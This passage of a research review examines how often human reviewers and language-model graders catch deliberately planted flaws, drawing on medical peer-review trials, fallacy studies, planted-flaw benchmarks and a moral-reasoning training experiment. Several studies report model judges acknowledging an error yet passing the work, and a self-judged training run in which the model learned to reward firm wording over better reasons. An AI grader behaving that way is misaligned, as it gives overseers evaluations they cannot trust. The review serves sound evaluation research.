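The averages probably understate what the reviewers could have found. Schroter and colleagues point out that some may have stopped once they had enough to reject the paper, and a reviewer who finds two fatal errors out of nine can still reach the right verdict. Even among reviewers with no extra training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, though the rest did not, despite its nine major errors. If a short moral argument has only one planted flaw, a grader who misses it has no others to find.

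Neither *BMJ* trial gave a comparison group the papers without the planted errors, so we don't know how often these reviewers object to sound work. This matters a lot for the recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would have been right every time. The counts of errors found are less affected, since reviewers got credit only for naming a particular error.

### Does training help?

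Schroter and colleagues were mainly interested in training. After the first paper, they gave one group of reviewers a full day of teaching on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. They posted a second group a package based on the same material to work through at home, and a control group got nothing. All three groups reviewed the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after the training.

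On the second paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors and the group taught in person found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the controls. The trained reviewers found about one more error than the controls but still missed about two-thirds of the nine.

On the third paper, the averages were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the differences were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for how well each group had started. The trained reviewers' averages went up slightly, which suggests they had not forgotten what they learned. The gap narrowed because the controls improved more. The controls may have learned from practice, or the errors in the third paper may have been easier for people without training to catch.

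The effect on recommendations lasted longer. The self-taught group recommended rejection more often than the controls on the second paper (92% against 76%) and the third (91% against 74%). Rejection was the right answer for these papers, but the trial included no sound papers, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from better judgment rather than a greater readiness to reject.

Reviewers who dropped out had found fewer errors in the first paper than those who stayed, an average of 2.11 compared with 2.67. The later averages therefore come from a somewhat better group than the journal started with.

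One-to-one teaching has not clearly worked better. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (2017), Wong, Strowd and colleagues gave 78 trainee neurologists at nine American hospital programmes a series of five papers, each with ten planted errors. The errors broke published guidelines for reporting medical research. Half of the trainees had a mentor, who was supposed to discuss each of the first four reviews with them.

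The mentored trainees agreed more strongly that the exercise had improved their understanding of research methods, with an average rating of 3.69 out of 5 compared with 2.61 for the others. But among the 51 trainees who took a knowledge test both before and after the exercise, the average score fell from 66% to 55%, and the difference between the mentored and unmentored groups was well within chance. The mentored trainees' reviews of the last paper were not significantly better either, on a standard scale of review quality.

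This is weak evidence against mentoring. Only 44 of the 78 trainees reviewed the last paper, and many mentors and trainees met less often than planned. The study also didn't report how many of the planted errors anyone found, so it can't show whether mentoring improved detection. But it gives a reason to distrust graders' own reports that a course has helped them. In the *BMJ* trial, too, 81% of those who answered after the workshop expected their reviews to improve.

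Reviews that combine several trials have had similar results. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) found that training did not improve the quality of reviewers' reports. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Both findings can be true, since a reviewer can catch one more error without writing a noticeably better report.

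### Does expertise help?

The evidence is mixed on whether experience or training helps reviewers catch more flaws. Spencer describes a 2007 study of 2,856 reviews by 308 reviewers that found no significant link between review quality and experience, academic rank, or formal training in statistics or epidemiology. But Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in those two subjects tended to write better reviews. Both findings are about overall review quality, which is only a rough guide to how many planted errors a reviewer would find.

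The evidence is somewhat better for adding a specialist with a narrow job. Bruce and colleagues combined two trials in which a journal added a reviewer to check the statistics, and found that this improved the finished papers by about 0.6 standard deviations. Giving reviewers a checklist had no clear effect. A journal of ethics could similarly give one reader a narrow job, checking only whether each step of an argument follows, and leave its importance and originality to someone else. However, the trials measured the quality of the revised papers, not how many errors the statistician caught.

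The trials of medical reviewers can't show whether philosophers are better than doctors at finding an equivocation, though one would expect them to be, since they have practice in taking arguments apart. The trials do suggest that a tester should measure the skill of a panel of philosophers before using their marks as the standard for other graders.

### Fallacies in short texts

People can do far better than the medical reviewers. Singh and colleagues tested three annotators with known fallacies, and the annotators caught 83% of them, although with only 24 judgments the true rate could be a good deal lower. The annotators read short online comments, and their only task was to judge whether the reasoning was good.

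A larger study used comments from the same collection. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 American adults to read 32 comments on news articles, half of which contained a fallacy. In one of the fallacious comments, the writer argued that a long-standing fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. After a short introduction to fallacies, participants rated each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were in that rating.

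The researchers divided participants into five groups and told each group something different about who had written the comments. The comments themselves were the same kind throughout, written by people with help from AI. For sound comments the label made little difference, and the average rating was 3.84. For fallacious comments it made a large one:

| What participants were told | Average rating of fallacious comments |
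|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| Nothing | 2.40 |

Readers who were told nothing rated the fallacious comments about 1.4 points below the sound ones. For readers who thought a human had written them, the difference was only about half a point.

The human label didn't raise the ratings of sound comments, so it seems to have made readers worse at telling good reasoning from bad, not just more generous. These readers also spent less time on the task, about 25 minutes compared with 28 for the other groups. Nahar and colleagues think the label reassured people, so they read less carefully.

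That explanation fits, but the effect is surprisingly large. Most people reading an unlabelled comment under a news story would presumably assume that a person wrote it, yet this group was the strictest of all. I would expect a much smaller gap between readers who were told that a person wrote the comment and readers who assumed it, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on its exact size.

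Participants were almost as confident when judging fallacious comments (an average of 3.86 out of 5) as when judging sound ones (3.90). They were more lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas than towards slippery slopes and appeals to what the majority thinks. This may be partly because the first two are easy to excuse with a charitable reading.

Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three models from 2025, and the labels made no clear difference to any model's ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated fallacious comments 1.24 points below sound ones, GPT-5.2 0.70 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.66 points. The models separated the two kinds of comment better than people who had seen a human label, but no better than people who had seen no label. These comparisons are rough, because two graders who are equally good at spotting fallacies may use wider or narrower ranges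 of the scale.

The participants rated comments without having to say what was wrong with them, so the study doesn't strictly measure a detection rate. Even experts often disagree about which comments in this collection are fallacious. Still, anyone testing graders on moral arguments should tell them nothing about who wrote each argument, or tell them the same thing about every argument's author. Otherwise a difference between two groups of graders might come from what they were told about authorship.

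### When flaws are rare

Half of the comments in that study were fallacious, which Nahar and colleagues list as a limitation because fallacies are presumably less common in ordinary reading. This may matter because, in research on visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in X-rays of suitcases, when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

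A grader who has read thirty sound essays in a row could miss a flaw in the next one for two reasons. The grader may start to skim and become worse at telling flawed essays from sound ones, or may read as carefully as before but want stronger evidence before calling an essay flawed.

Asha, the grader who caught 80% of flaws and wrongly flagged 10% of clean arguments when half the arguments were flawed, can illustrate the second possibility. If flaws become rare and she grows more cautious, she might wrongly flag only 2% of clean arguments. If her sensitivity stays the same, her hit rate falls to about 53%. In 1,000 arguments, 50 of them flawed, she would catch about 26 flaws instead of 40. She would also raise only 19 false alarms instead of 95, so more of her flags would be right. That is an improvement for some purposes, but anyone who relied on the 80% from the balanced test would greatly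 underestimate how many flaws she misses.

Rarity may have a weaker or stronger effect on people following an argument than on people searching a picture. It probably doesn't explain why the medical reviewers missed flaws, since the *BMJ* publishes only a small proportion of the papers it receives and its reviewers must be used to finding faults.

Measuring directly how the rarity of flaws affects a grader's detection rate takes a lot of reading. With flaws in 5% of arguments, a grader would have to read 600 arguments to meet 30 flawed ones. Each grader would read far less if 30 graders each read the same 19 clean arguments and one flawed argument, with a different flawed argument for each grader. The tester could then compare the group's detection rate with that of a similar group who each read ten clean and ten flawed arguments. This would show how much rarity matters for graders in general,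 but not how good any one grader is at catching flaws.

### From trial reports to moral arguments

The figure of a quarter to a third is not a reliable forecast for moral arguments, which are easier to check in several ways. A moral argument may be a single paragraph, while a trial report runs to many pages and, as Martyn says, takes at least a couple of hours to review. The reviewer of a trial also has to notice what is missing, such as an explanation of how the researchers assigned patients to groups, whereas in Dana's case both uses of "responsible" are on the page.

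Other differences make flaws harder to catch in moral arguments than in medical papers. Medicine has published standards for what a trial report should contain, and reviewers can check a paper against them item by item. Walton's critical questions can be used similarly for everyday arguments, but many of them have no agreed answer when the subject is moral. Readers of a moral argument also often repair a weak step without noticing, whereas a medical reviewer is unlikely to excuse biased randomisation by assuming that the researchers meant something sensible. Graders' views also affect how hard they look, because people tend to examine an argument more closely when they dislike its conclusion.

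The instructions probably affect how many flaws graders catch as much as the subject does. The medical reviewers had to judge a whole paper, including its originality and importance, and nobody had asked them to look for planted mistakes. Singh and colleagues' annotators only had to judge the reasoning. Someone marking an ethics essay is usually closer to the reviewers, because they have to give a grade and consider many things besides logic.

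To find out whether graders miss flaws because they can't see them or because they aren't looking, a tester can ask for a grade and comments first, then ask whether any step of the argument fails. A grader who finds the flaw only after the second question could see it but hadn't been looking. The tester also has to ask that question about arguments without planted flaws, since it may lead graders to find faults that aren't there.

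## How often do model graders catch planted flaws?

Language models caught at most about a third of the planted flaws in one recent test and nearly all of them in another. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the models could check and what the testers told them to look for. None of these tests used moral arguments. The closest one used research proposals, where a grader has to judge whether an experiment would support its conclusion, much as a grader of moral arguments judges whether the reasons support the verdict.

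### Pairs of research proposals

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from a paper that a leading conference selected for a talk or other special recognition. The other is the same proposal with one planted flaw, such as tuning a system on the same test data that will later measure its accuracy, which inflates the measured accuracy. The most common flaw, found in about a fifth of the pairs, is changing something else along with the thing under study, so that nobody could tell which caused the result.

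A language model planned each flaw before editing the prose, and the typical edit changed only 2% of a proposal of about 1,050 words. Each pair then had to pass a series of checks, with one chance of repair:

- The original proposal had to match the paper and make sense by itself.
- The edited detail had to differ from what the paper describes, including its side experiments.
- The edit had to change the experiment, so that no single experiment could fit both descriptions.
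- A reader had to be able to find the flaw without seeing the paper.
- Neither proposal could contain odd wording or other clues to which was the flawed one.

Anthropic's Claude models did all of this work, so their blind spots may have shaped the test. The researchers also removed pairs that a panel of models had already solved. That lowers the scores, as a similar filter did in FLAWS, though three of the strongest models still all solved 963 of the 1,858 pairs that remained.

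The models had to choose the more methodologically sound proposal in each pair. They saw every pair twice, once in each order, and got credit only if they were right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest. The two models were right 86–88% of the time when each order was scored separately.

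The best models failed on about one pair in five, even though the two proposals in each pair were nearly identical and one was supposed to be worse. Some failures were not due to model error.

### Was the answer key right?

People with graduate training in machine learning audited 210 pairs, one person per pair. They first chose the sounder proposal without knowing which one contained the planted flaw, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and serious. They accepted 166 pairs. The sample had a larger share of hard pairs than the whole set, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 86% of the whole set is valid (95% confidence interval: 81% to 91%).

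When auditors rejected a pair, they usually agreed that the edit had changed the experiment, but not that it had clearly made the experiment worse. One wrote, "I think both are valid choices." Auditors rejected about a third of the pairs that all three top models had missed, but only 7% of those that at least two had solved. So some of Opus 5's apparent errors are probably mistakes in the answer key. A test on moral arguments would be at least as exposed to this problem, because an expert who shares the author's moral outlook may find the "flawed" version defensible.

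In the blind stage, the auditors picked the original proposal 59% of the time and the flawed one 35% of the time, and called the rest unclear. The 59% should not be compared directly with Opus 5's score, because Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of human performance. The sample was unusually hard, and the blind choice was mainly a way to get auditors to engage with the proposals before seeing the answer.

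The blind choices support having a second stage. Auditors preferred the flawed proposal in 73 pairs, and in 46 of those they accepted the flaw as real once they saw it. Some had presumably overlooked a real mistake. Others may have been too ready to accept the official explanation, but with one auditor per pair we can't tell how many did so.

### The order of reading

When a model was right in only one order, that was usually the order with the sound proposal first. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order on 871 pairs, nearly half the test. The researchers have no clear explanation, but they suspect that reading the flawed version first distorts how the model judges the sound one. Even when their answers were right in both orders, several models reported less confidence and reasoned at greater length when the sound proposal came second.

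A model that always picked the first proposal would be right in one order on every pair without noticing any flaw. To test for this, the researchers had Opus 4.7 compare the reasoning behind each correct choice made in one order with the record of the planted flaw. The reasoning passed only if it identified the detail that had changed, what it had changed to, and why that was harmful. Of 8,781 cases, 85.5% passed. Nearly all the others identified the right detail but gave a different reason, and eight found no flaw.

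So most of these successes were not luck. A model would explain the flaw correctly in one order but choose the flawed proposal in the other. Opus 4.6, which did this most often, had correctly explained the flaw in 92% of the cases where it succeeded in only one order.

The check doesn't cover pairs that the models solved in both orders, although luck is a less likely explanation for those. A model did the checking, but when a Google model and an OpenAI model reviewed 80 of the cases it had passed, the Google model agreed on 79 and the OpenAI model on 73. The more important limit is that finding the changed sentence is easy in a paired test, and the models were inconsistent on the harder question of whether the change matters.

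### Detail and openness taken for rigour

In the reasoning behind their wrong choices, the models often identified the planted change and excused it. One model identified that a flawed design let a system use information it should not have had, but called the leak "explicitly disclosed which is preferable to an unspecified procedure". Other models preferred a flawed design because it followed common practice in the field, or repeated the design's own justification as if it were evidence. One model wrote that leaving failures out of a win rate "raises a red flag" when it read the sound proposal first, but praised the same exclusion when it read the sound proposal second.

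A moral essay could earn undeserved marks in the same way. In Dana's case, a writer might say, "I use 'responsible' in the ordinary sense, for anyone whose actions led to the harm," and then conclude that Dana was careless. The definition is specific, openly stated and conventional, but it doesn't follow that she was careless. To find out whether such sentences make graders less likely to catch a flaw, a tester could plant the same equivocation in two versions of an essay, one with the definition and one without.

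### One proposal at a time

Graders normally have no corrected copy to compare against, so Ebadian and colleagues also had models rate each proposal in 1,000 of the pairs by itself, from 0 to 100. Opus 5 was still the best model, giving the sound proposal the higher average rating in 68.8% of pairs, counting a tie as half. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it saw both proposals together.

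On the bell-curve model used earlier, 68.8% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7, lower than the 1.03 of Ben, the suspicious grader. The pairs are deliberately hard, so this probably understates how well Opus 5 could catch ordinary flaws. On the other hand, the test counted any lower score as a catch, whatever the reason for it. Giving the models a rubric written for each item did not close the gap.

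### Wrong steps behind right answers

Readers may check an argument less carefully when its conclusion looks right. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026), a test of engineering reasoning, planted 60 conceptual errors in correct worked solutions. Each error misstated a rule, criterion or formula but changed no numbers, so the calculation still reached the right answer. Four model judges assessed each faulty step and, separately, the original step. A judge got credit only if it objected to the faulty step and not to the original.

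The judges labelled at most about a third of the faulty steps as errors, although they had a correct solution to compare them with. They raised no false alarms. Even counting steps labelled "Other", a category for irrelevant or nonsensical steps, the best total was 33 of 60.

The judges' lapse is partly excusable, because a charitable marker may treat a misstated formula as a slip of the pen if all the student's numbers come from the right one. The calculation doesn't depend on the misstatement, whereas the conclusion of a moral argument should depend on the planted flaw, which may make the flaw easier to catch. But the result does suggest that a model may pass a badly stated principle when a moral essay reaches the verdict the model expected.

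Human experts did much better on a different task in the same project. Fifteen engineers reviewed the templates that generate the test's problems and rejected every one with a planted error. But the planted errors were wrong constants, signs, unit conversions and results. The engineers also knew that some templates were faulty, and had solved an example by hand before seeing the answer. The templates' unplanted mistakes allow a better comparison. After an initial round of corrections, three model judges passed 147 of the 150 templates, and a majority of the experts then rejected 15 of those 147.

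### What the grader can check

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) varied how much evidence the judges saw. AI agents carried out tasks in a simulated patient-record system, such as checking a patient's potassium and ordering a supplement if it was low. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too large or a skipped lab test. Six openly available models judged the faulty and correct runs separately.

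The table shows the share of faulty runs the judges flagged minus the share of the correct originals they flagged, so a judge that flagged everything would score zero.

| What the judges saw | Errors that leave the final answer unchanged | Errors that change it | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's actions as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
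| The record system's replies as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer had no way to detect a skipped test, yet they flagged more than half of the correct runs. Once they could see the patient's records, they caught most errors and raised few false alarms.

Showing judges the agent's reasoning did not help them overall, and it made one type of error harder to catch. When an agent reported a laboratory value that contradicted the patient's record, adding the reasoning lowered the judges' score by 0.18, to 0.45. With all the evidence available, judges flagged only 49% of these misreported values, but at least 93% of wrong patients, doses, units and codes.

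Some judges noticed the contradiction but passed the run anyway. In nine of the 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri read, the judge acknowledged that the value was wrong. Similarly, some models explained a research flaw and then chose the flawed proposal, and Gemini gave a generous mark to a mathematics proof that it had faulted.

For moral arguments, this matters mainly for false premises, since a grader can detect an equivocation from the text alone. A false claim about kidney donors is closer to the case in the top row of the table, because the grader can check it only against its own memory. A tester who plants false premises should decide in advance whether graders may look things up, and should expect more false alarms if they can't.

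### Errors that a rubric leaves out

A grader that follows a rubric faithfully can still miss a flaw if no criterion covers it. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this with three sets of medical questions that come with rubrics. They took a model's answers and had another model add one clinically important error to each, choosing from 13 types. Then they scored both versions with the original rubric.

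The original answer and the altered one most often got the same score. On HealthBench, the set with the best result, the original beat the altered answer in 59.9% of pairs, counting each tie as half a win (guessing would give 50%). On its sister set, HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, the rubrics did little better than chance. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high got the same score as the original.

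The unnoticed errors were often clinically important. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 altered answers, with two reviewers per answer, and 80% of their reviews said that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed especially strongly about wrong doses, which were among the errors that the rubrics caught least often. The rubrics did better on errors that their writers could foresee, such as telling a patient with a serious condition to wait, but no writer can include a criterion for every possible wrong number.

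More specific criteria help. In a separate test using rubrics written around the facts of each question, the correct answer beat a subtly false one in 79% of the hardest pairs. When the researchers removed the criteria that required checking a fact, this fell to 66%, and the share of ties rose from 4% to 39%.

Rubrics for moral reasoning could easily have the same gap. A rubric for Dana's case might give marks for considering the boy's injury, mentioning that Dana was sober and reaching a clear conclusion. The passage that uses "responsible" in two senses would meet all three criteria. A low detection rate would then result from a fault in the rubric and would be weak evidence about the model's ability to follow the argument. A tester can separate these two explanations by having the same model grade the same passages with and without the rubric.

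### Telling the grader what to look for

Models catch more flaws when the instructions tell them what to look for. Ebadian and colleagues gave two models 896 of the harder pairs of research proposals and told them that one proposal in each pair contained a planted flaw. Both models did better than when they were only asked to pick the sounder design, and naming the type of flaw produced the largest further gain. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers had selected pairs that at least one of three models had failed, and the two tested models were among those three. The models also improved when they received separate critiques of both designs, without being told that either contained a planted flaw.

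In Farrow and colleagues' study, adding a criterion for each type of error raised detection to 91% for fabricated evidence and 62% for wrong treatments. But the grader also marked genuine evidence as fabricated, especially studies too recent to be in its training data. The researchers then tried searching for outside evidence on 380 pairs that the ordinary rubrics had scored equally. In about 78% of these pairs, the search identified the planted error and found it unsupported. It also found unsupported claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real errors, since nobody had verified the originals.

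General advice seems to help less. Ghafouri tried asking the judges for an overall verdict, asking them for a step-by-step check and giving them a clinical safety checklist. When the judges saw the same evidence, these instructions never changed their scores by more than 0.10. Once the judges could see the patient's records, they caught most errors anyway, which left less room for instructions to help.

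A model that spots an equivocation when the tester asks about one may still overlook it while marking an essay as a whole.

### Noticing a fallacy without being asked

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this difference directly in *Beyond Detection*. They wrote 1,260 short scenes in Chinese in which one character uses a fallacy on another, then varied the characters to make about 50,000. In one kind of scene, a farmer promotes a new apple by quoting a few happy customers. A model plays the buyer, and nobody mentions fallacies. If the buyer replies that a few customers can't speak for the whole market, the model has noticed the problem. Afterwards, the buyer's trusted friend asks what the buyer would do and why, so that the model can state any doubts it left out of its reply for the sake of politeness.

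When the researchers asked five models outright whether a text contained a fallacy, the models caught between 59% and 94% of the fallacies, with an average of about 81%. In conversation, they noticed between 21% and 53%, with an average of about 34%, even after the friend's questions.

The high figures need caution because a model that always answered "yes" would probably have got a perfect score on the direct test. That test seems to have contained only fallacies, since the published F1 scores are exactly what these hit rates would give with no false alarms.

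The low detection rates may be partly due to politeness. GPT-4-Turbo detected 27% of the fallacies by default, 60% when playing a "critical" character and 5% when playing an "insecure" one. It could evidently detect more than its default replies showed. It also detected fewer fallacies from family and friends than from strangers, and it was worst at detecting emotional appeals. None of the scenes contained sound arguments, so the critical character might have objected to those too.

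Models that rejected the conclusion had not always seen the fallacy. In one scene, a character dismisses a plan to teach philosophy in schools by saying that people without philosophical training can't judge the question. The model playing the plan's supporter defended it only by repeating the benefits of philosophy and never objected to the personal attack. Similarly, a grader may give an essay a low mark because it disagrees with the verdict, without noticing the planted flaw.

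Automatic peer review is another open-ended task, and it is closer to essay marking than a conversation about apples is. Ebadian and colleagues cite a test by Dycke and Gurevych (2025), who made the logic of research papers faulty and checked whether model-written reviews reflected the flaws. The paper's title states the result, *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*.

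### A model that found nearly everything

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, report a much better result. They trained eight programs to predict whether stroke patients would die or become dependent on others. They then made 24 flawed copies, each with one of three faults:

- It predicted too low a risk for some group of patients.
- It treated a known danger sign as protective.
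- Its predictions jumped at an arbitrary point, such as a particular age.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each program three times and found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each program always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 programs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The only fault it missed was the smallest of the reversed danger signs.

GPT-6 Astra could test the programs without seeing inside them, by submitting invented patients and reading the predictions. To check whether a program treated an irregular heartbeat as protective, it could submit two patients who differed only in their heartbeat and compare the results. A grader of moral arguments has no comparable test. It can read Dana's argument with "responsible" fixed in one sense and then in the other, but it has to judge for itself whether each version works.

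The instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, and the flaws were large. A simple script that Liu and Yang wrote to find those three kinds caught all 24. We therefore learn little from the study about how well a model finds flaws when it isn't told which kinds to expect.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. It listed an average of 17.3 problems per run on the clean programs and 10.0 on the flawed ones. Of the reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the program.

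If any reported problem counted as a flag, the false-alarm rate would be 88%, since 21 of the 24 runs on clean programs listed at least one. But the model put the planted fault first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. Graders of moral arguments could also rank their objections, and the tester could count only the top one for both clean and flawed arguments.

### Newer and larger models

Newer models mostly do better. On the research proposals, counting only answers that were correct in both orders, the score rose from 43% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 77.9% with Opus 5. More time to reason also helped, but Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting matched or beat most other models at their best settings.

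Progress has been uneven. The number of pairs that OpenAI's models got right in only one order fell from 382 for GPT-5.2 to 299 for GPT-5.4 and 261 for GPT-5.5. For Anthropic's models, it rose from 605 with Opus 4.5 to 871 with Opus 4.6, then fell to 435 with Opus 4.7. Testers therefore can't assume that a grader will still pass after an upgrade.

Larger models also scored higher within each of two families in Ghafouri's study, although in one family the gain may have come only from flagging runs more readily. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss caught 96% of the errors and flagged 14% of the correct runs, while the smaller caught 71% and flagged 1%. The two may be equally good at telling faulty runs from correct ones, since their d′ values, which measure that ability, are about 2.8 and 2.9.

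In the one direct test of specialist training, MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with extra medical training, did worse than the ordinary version. It missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while no other judge missed any when given the same evidence and instructions. A model trained on moral philosophy may therefore not grade moral arguments better than a general one. Combining all six judges raised the score only from 0.81, for the best single judge, to 0.85, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

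The five models that Niu and colleagues tested date from early 2025 or before, so current models probably notice more fallacies in conversation. GPT-6 Astra was not among the models that compared research proposals, and we can't infer from its success with the stroke programs how it would do when it can only read.

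## What is known about graders of moral and philosophical arguments?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have planted flaws in moral justifications and compared how often human and model graders catch them, though a small or very recent one may exist. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) lists the datasets most similar to it, including collections of fallacies, critiques of computer code and short arguments rated by crowd workers. None of these puts known errors into moral arguments. Without such a study, nobody knows what share of planted equivocations a philosopher would catch in a moral essay, or whether a language model would do better.

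The most closely related studies test other things, such as whether a model grader agrees with people about which argument is better or whether it can tell a good objection from a bad one.

### Rewarding a model for arguing well

The clearest warning about relying on agreement is a training experiment by De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet. They took 156 moral dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to confirm that nobody could fulfil both of the conflicting duties. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 argued each dilemma from an assigned ethical theory, such as Kant's or utilitarianism, and wrote eight answers each time. The same model then compared the answers in pairs, and the training rewarded the ones it picked.

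To test the model as a judge, the researchers gave it 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people and rated by crowd workers, presenting each pair in both orders. When the model chose the same argument both times, its choice matched the crowd workers' preference in 78.5% of pairs. A larger Gemma 4 model that was not involved in the training reached 80.4%.

These figures exclude pairs on which a judge declared a tie or changed its choice when the order of the arguments was reversed. Such pairs made up 33.5% of the total for the small model and 10.7% for the large one. The small model chose people's preferred argument in both orders for about 52% of all pairs, and the large model did so for about 72%. Both models agreed with people at close to chance when the preference was slight, and more than 90% of the time when it was strong.

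The training had mixed effects:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Answer accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model picks the intended moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and consistent, but its judgment didn't improve. It accepted the user's framing slightly more often, according to its own scoring. When the larger model scored the same answers, it also found an increase, of 4.3 percentage points, but it rated more than half of the original answers as accepting the framing. The direction of the change is therefore more believable than either set of figures.

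The trained model also used "must" and "should" much more often, and "because" and "though" less often. Of the style features the researchers tracked, the judge's rewards most favoured words like "must".

### Why agreement with people was not enough

According to Cooper and colleagues, arguments in collections like the one used to check the judge are only a sentence or two long. A judge can agree with crowd workers about such arguments by sharing their preferences, without having to detect a false premise in a long argument. If it also slightly prefers firm language, its agreement with them will drop only a little. Training can then turn this slight preference into a large change, because the model being trained produces more of whatever is rewarded, and writing "must" more often is probably easier than finding better reasons.

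Nobody checked the judge on the trained model's arguments, and no person rated those arguments. Repeating the original check would not have revealed a problem. The model being trained was also the judge, so training changed the judge too, but its rate of agreement with people barely changed, from 82.4% before training to 82.2% after, on the pairs that both versions could decide.

Testing the judge with planted flaws might have exposed the problem before training began. The researchers could have given it pairs of arguments in which the sound one was cautious and the flawed one used "must" repeatedly. A judge that kept choosing the flawed argument would have been a bad source of rewards, however well it agreed with crowd workers.

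To test for the framing problem, a tester would have to plant the flaw elsewhere, for example by putting a false assumption in the user's question and checking whether the judge marks down an answer that adopts it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues point out that ethics has no automatic checker "that would penalize a false premise". Planting a false premise would make such a penalty possible, but only for that premise.

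It is less clear that planted flaws would have prevented the loss of accuracy on fables. In a second run, the training shaped the model's private reasoning as well as its answers, which recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points lost. That model also judged its own arguments, so the choice of judge can't explain the whole loss. The researchers ran each version of the training only once, and another run might give a somewhat different result.

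### Defending a verdict under questioning

Henselmans and colleagues tested how well nine models could defend their moral verdicts, without asking which argument people prefer. For each defence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the argumentation scheme and adapted the scheme's critical questions to the case. The model under test answered the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored the answers using Govier's conditions. Where possible, the researchers did this twice for each verdict, once for the reasoning before it and once for the justification the model gave the user.

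The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed for 89.6% of the 3,389 defences, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance. If both judged that about the same share of defences had failed, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be roughly 0.65. Human review settled the 352 disagreements.

The judges also disagreed most about the two models that together produced about two-thirds of the failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3. They disagreed on 29% and 30% of these models' defences, respectively, compared with less than 5% for each of the other seven models. The disagreement over Claude's defences doesn't seem to come from Claude favouring itself. Claude failed about half of its own defences for not answering the questions as a whole, and GPT-5.4 failed them at almost the same rate.

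The paper reports no human check of the 3,037 defences on which the judges agreed. If both judges overlooked a word that changed meaning within a defence, nobody would have found out. A planted flaw would have revealed the mistake.

Henselmans and colleagues say that their method catches defences that contradict themselves or rest on false premises. They count 144 occasions on which a judge gave the lowest mark for keeping a stable position, which meant that the model had contradicted or abandoned its original argument. Each time, the same judge also failed the defence for not answering the questions as a whole. That agreement may not confirm the claim, because the judge gave both marks after reading the defence once, so a bad general impression could have lowered both. For false premises, the researchers give neither a count nor an example.

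Even the count of 144 doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many contradictions the defences contained. The judges caught nearly all of them if there were 150, but missed most if there were 500.

Defences that scored badly on grounds used words such as "might", "may" and "perhaps" about 50% more often than the rest. A cautious answer may well give less support to its conclusion, so the judges could have been right to mark it down. But the judge in the training experiment also rewarded firm language, and neither study can separate the effect of firm language on marks from the effect of good reasons. A tester could separate them by writing both the clean and flawed versions of an argument in cautious language and again in firm language. If a grader's marks depended more on the tone than on the flaw, its marks for other moral arguments would deserve little trust.

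### Telling a good objection from a bad one

A grader who calls an argument flawed is making an objection, which may itself be wrong. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests whether models can tell when an objection is wrong. It contains 1,461 objections to 560 position texts on topics including ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and decision theory. Experts gave each objection an overall rating from 0 to 1, and also rated qualities such as how central its target is and how well it succeeds.

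One position text in the 2025 version claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

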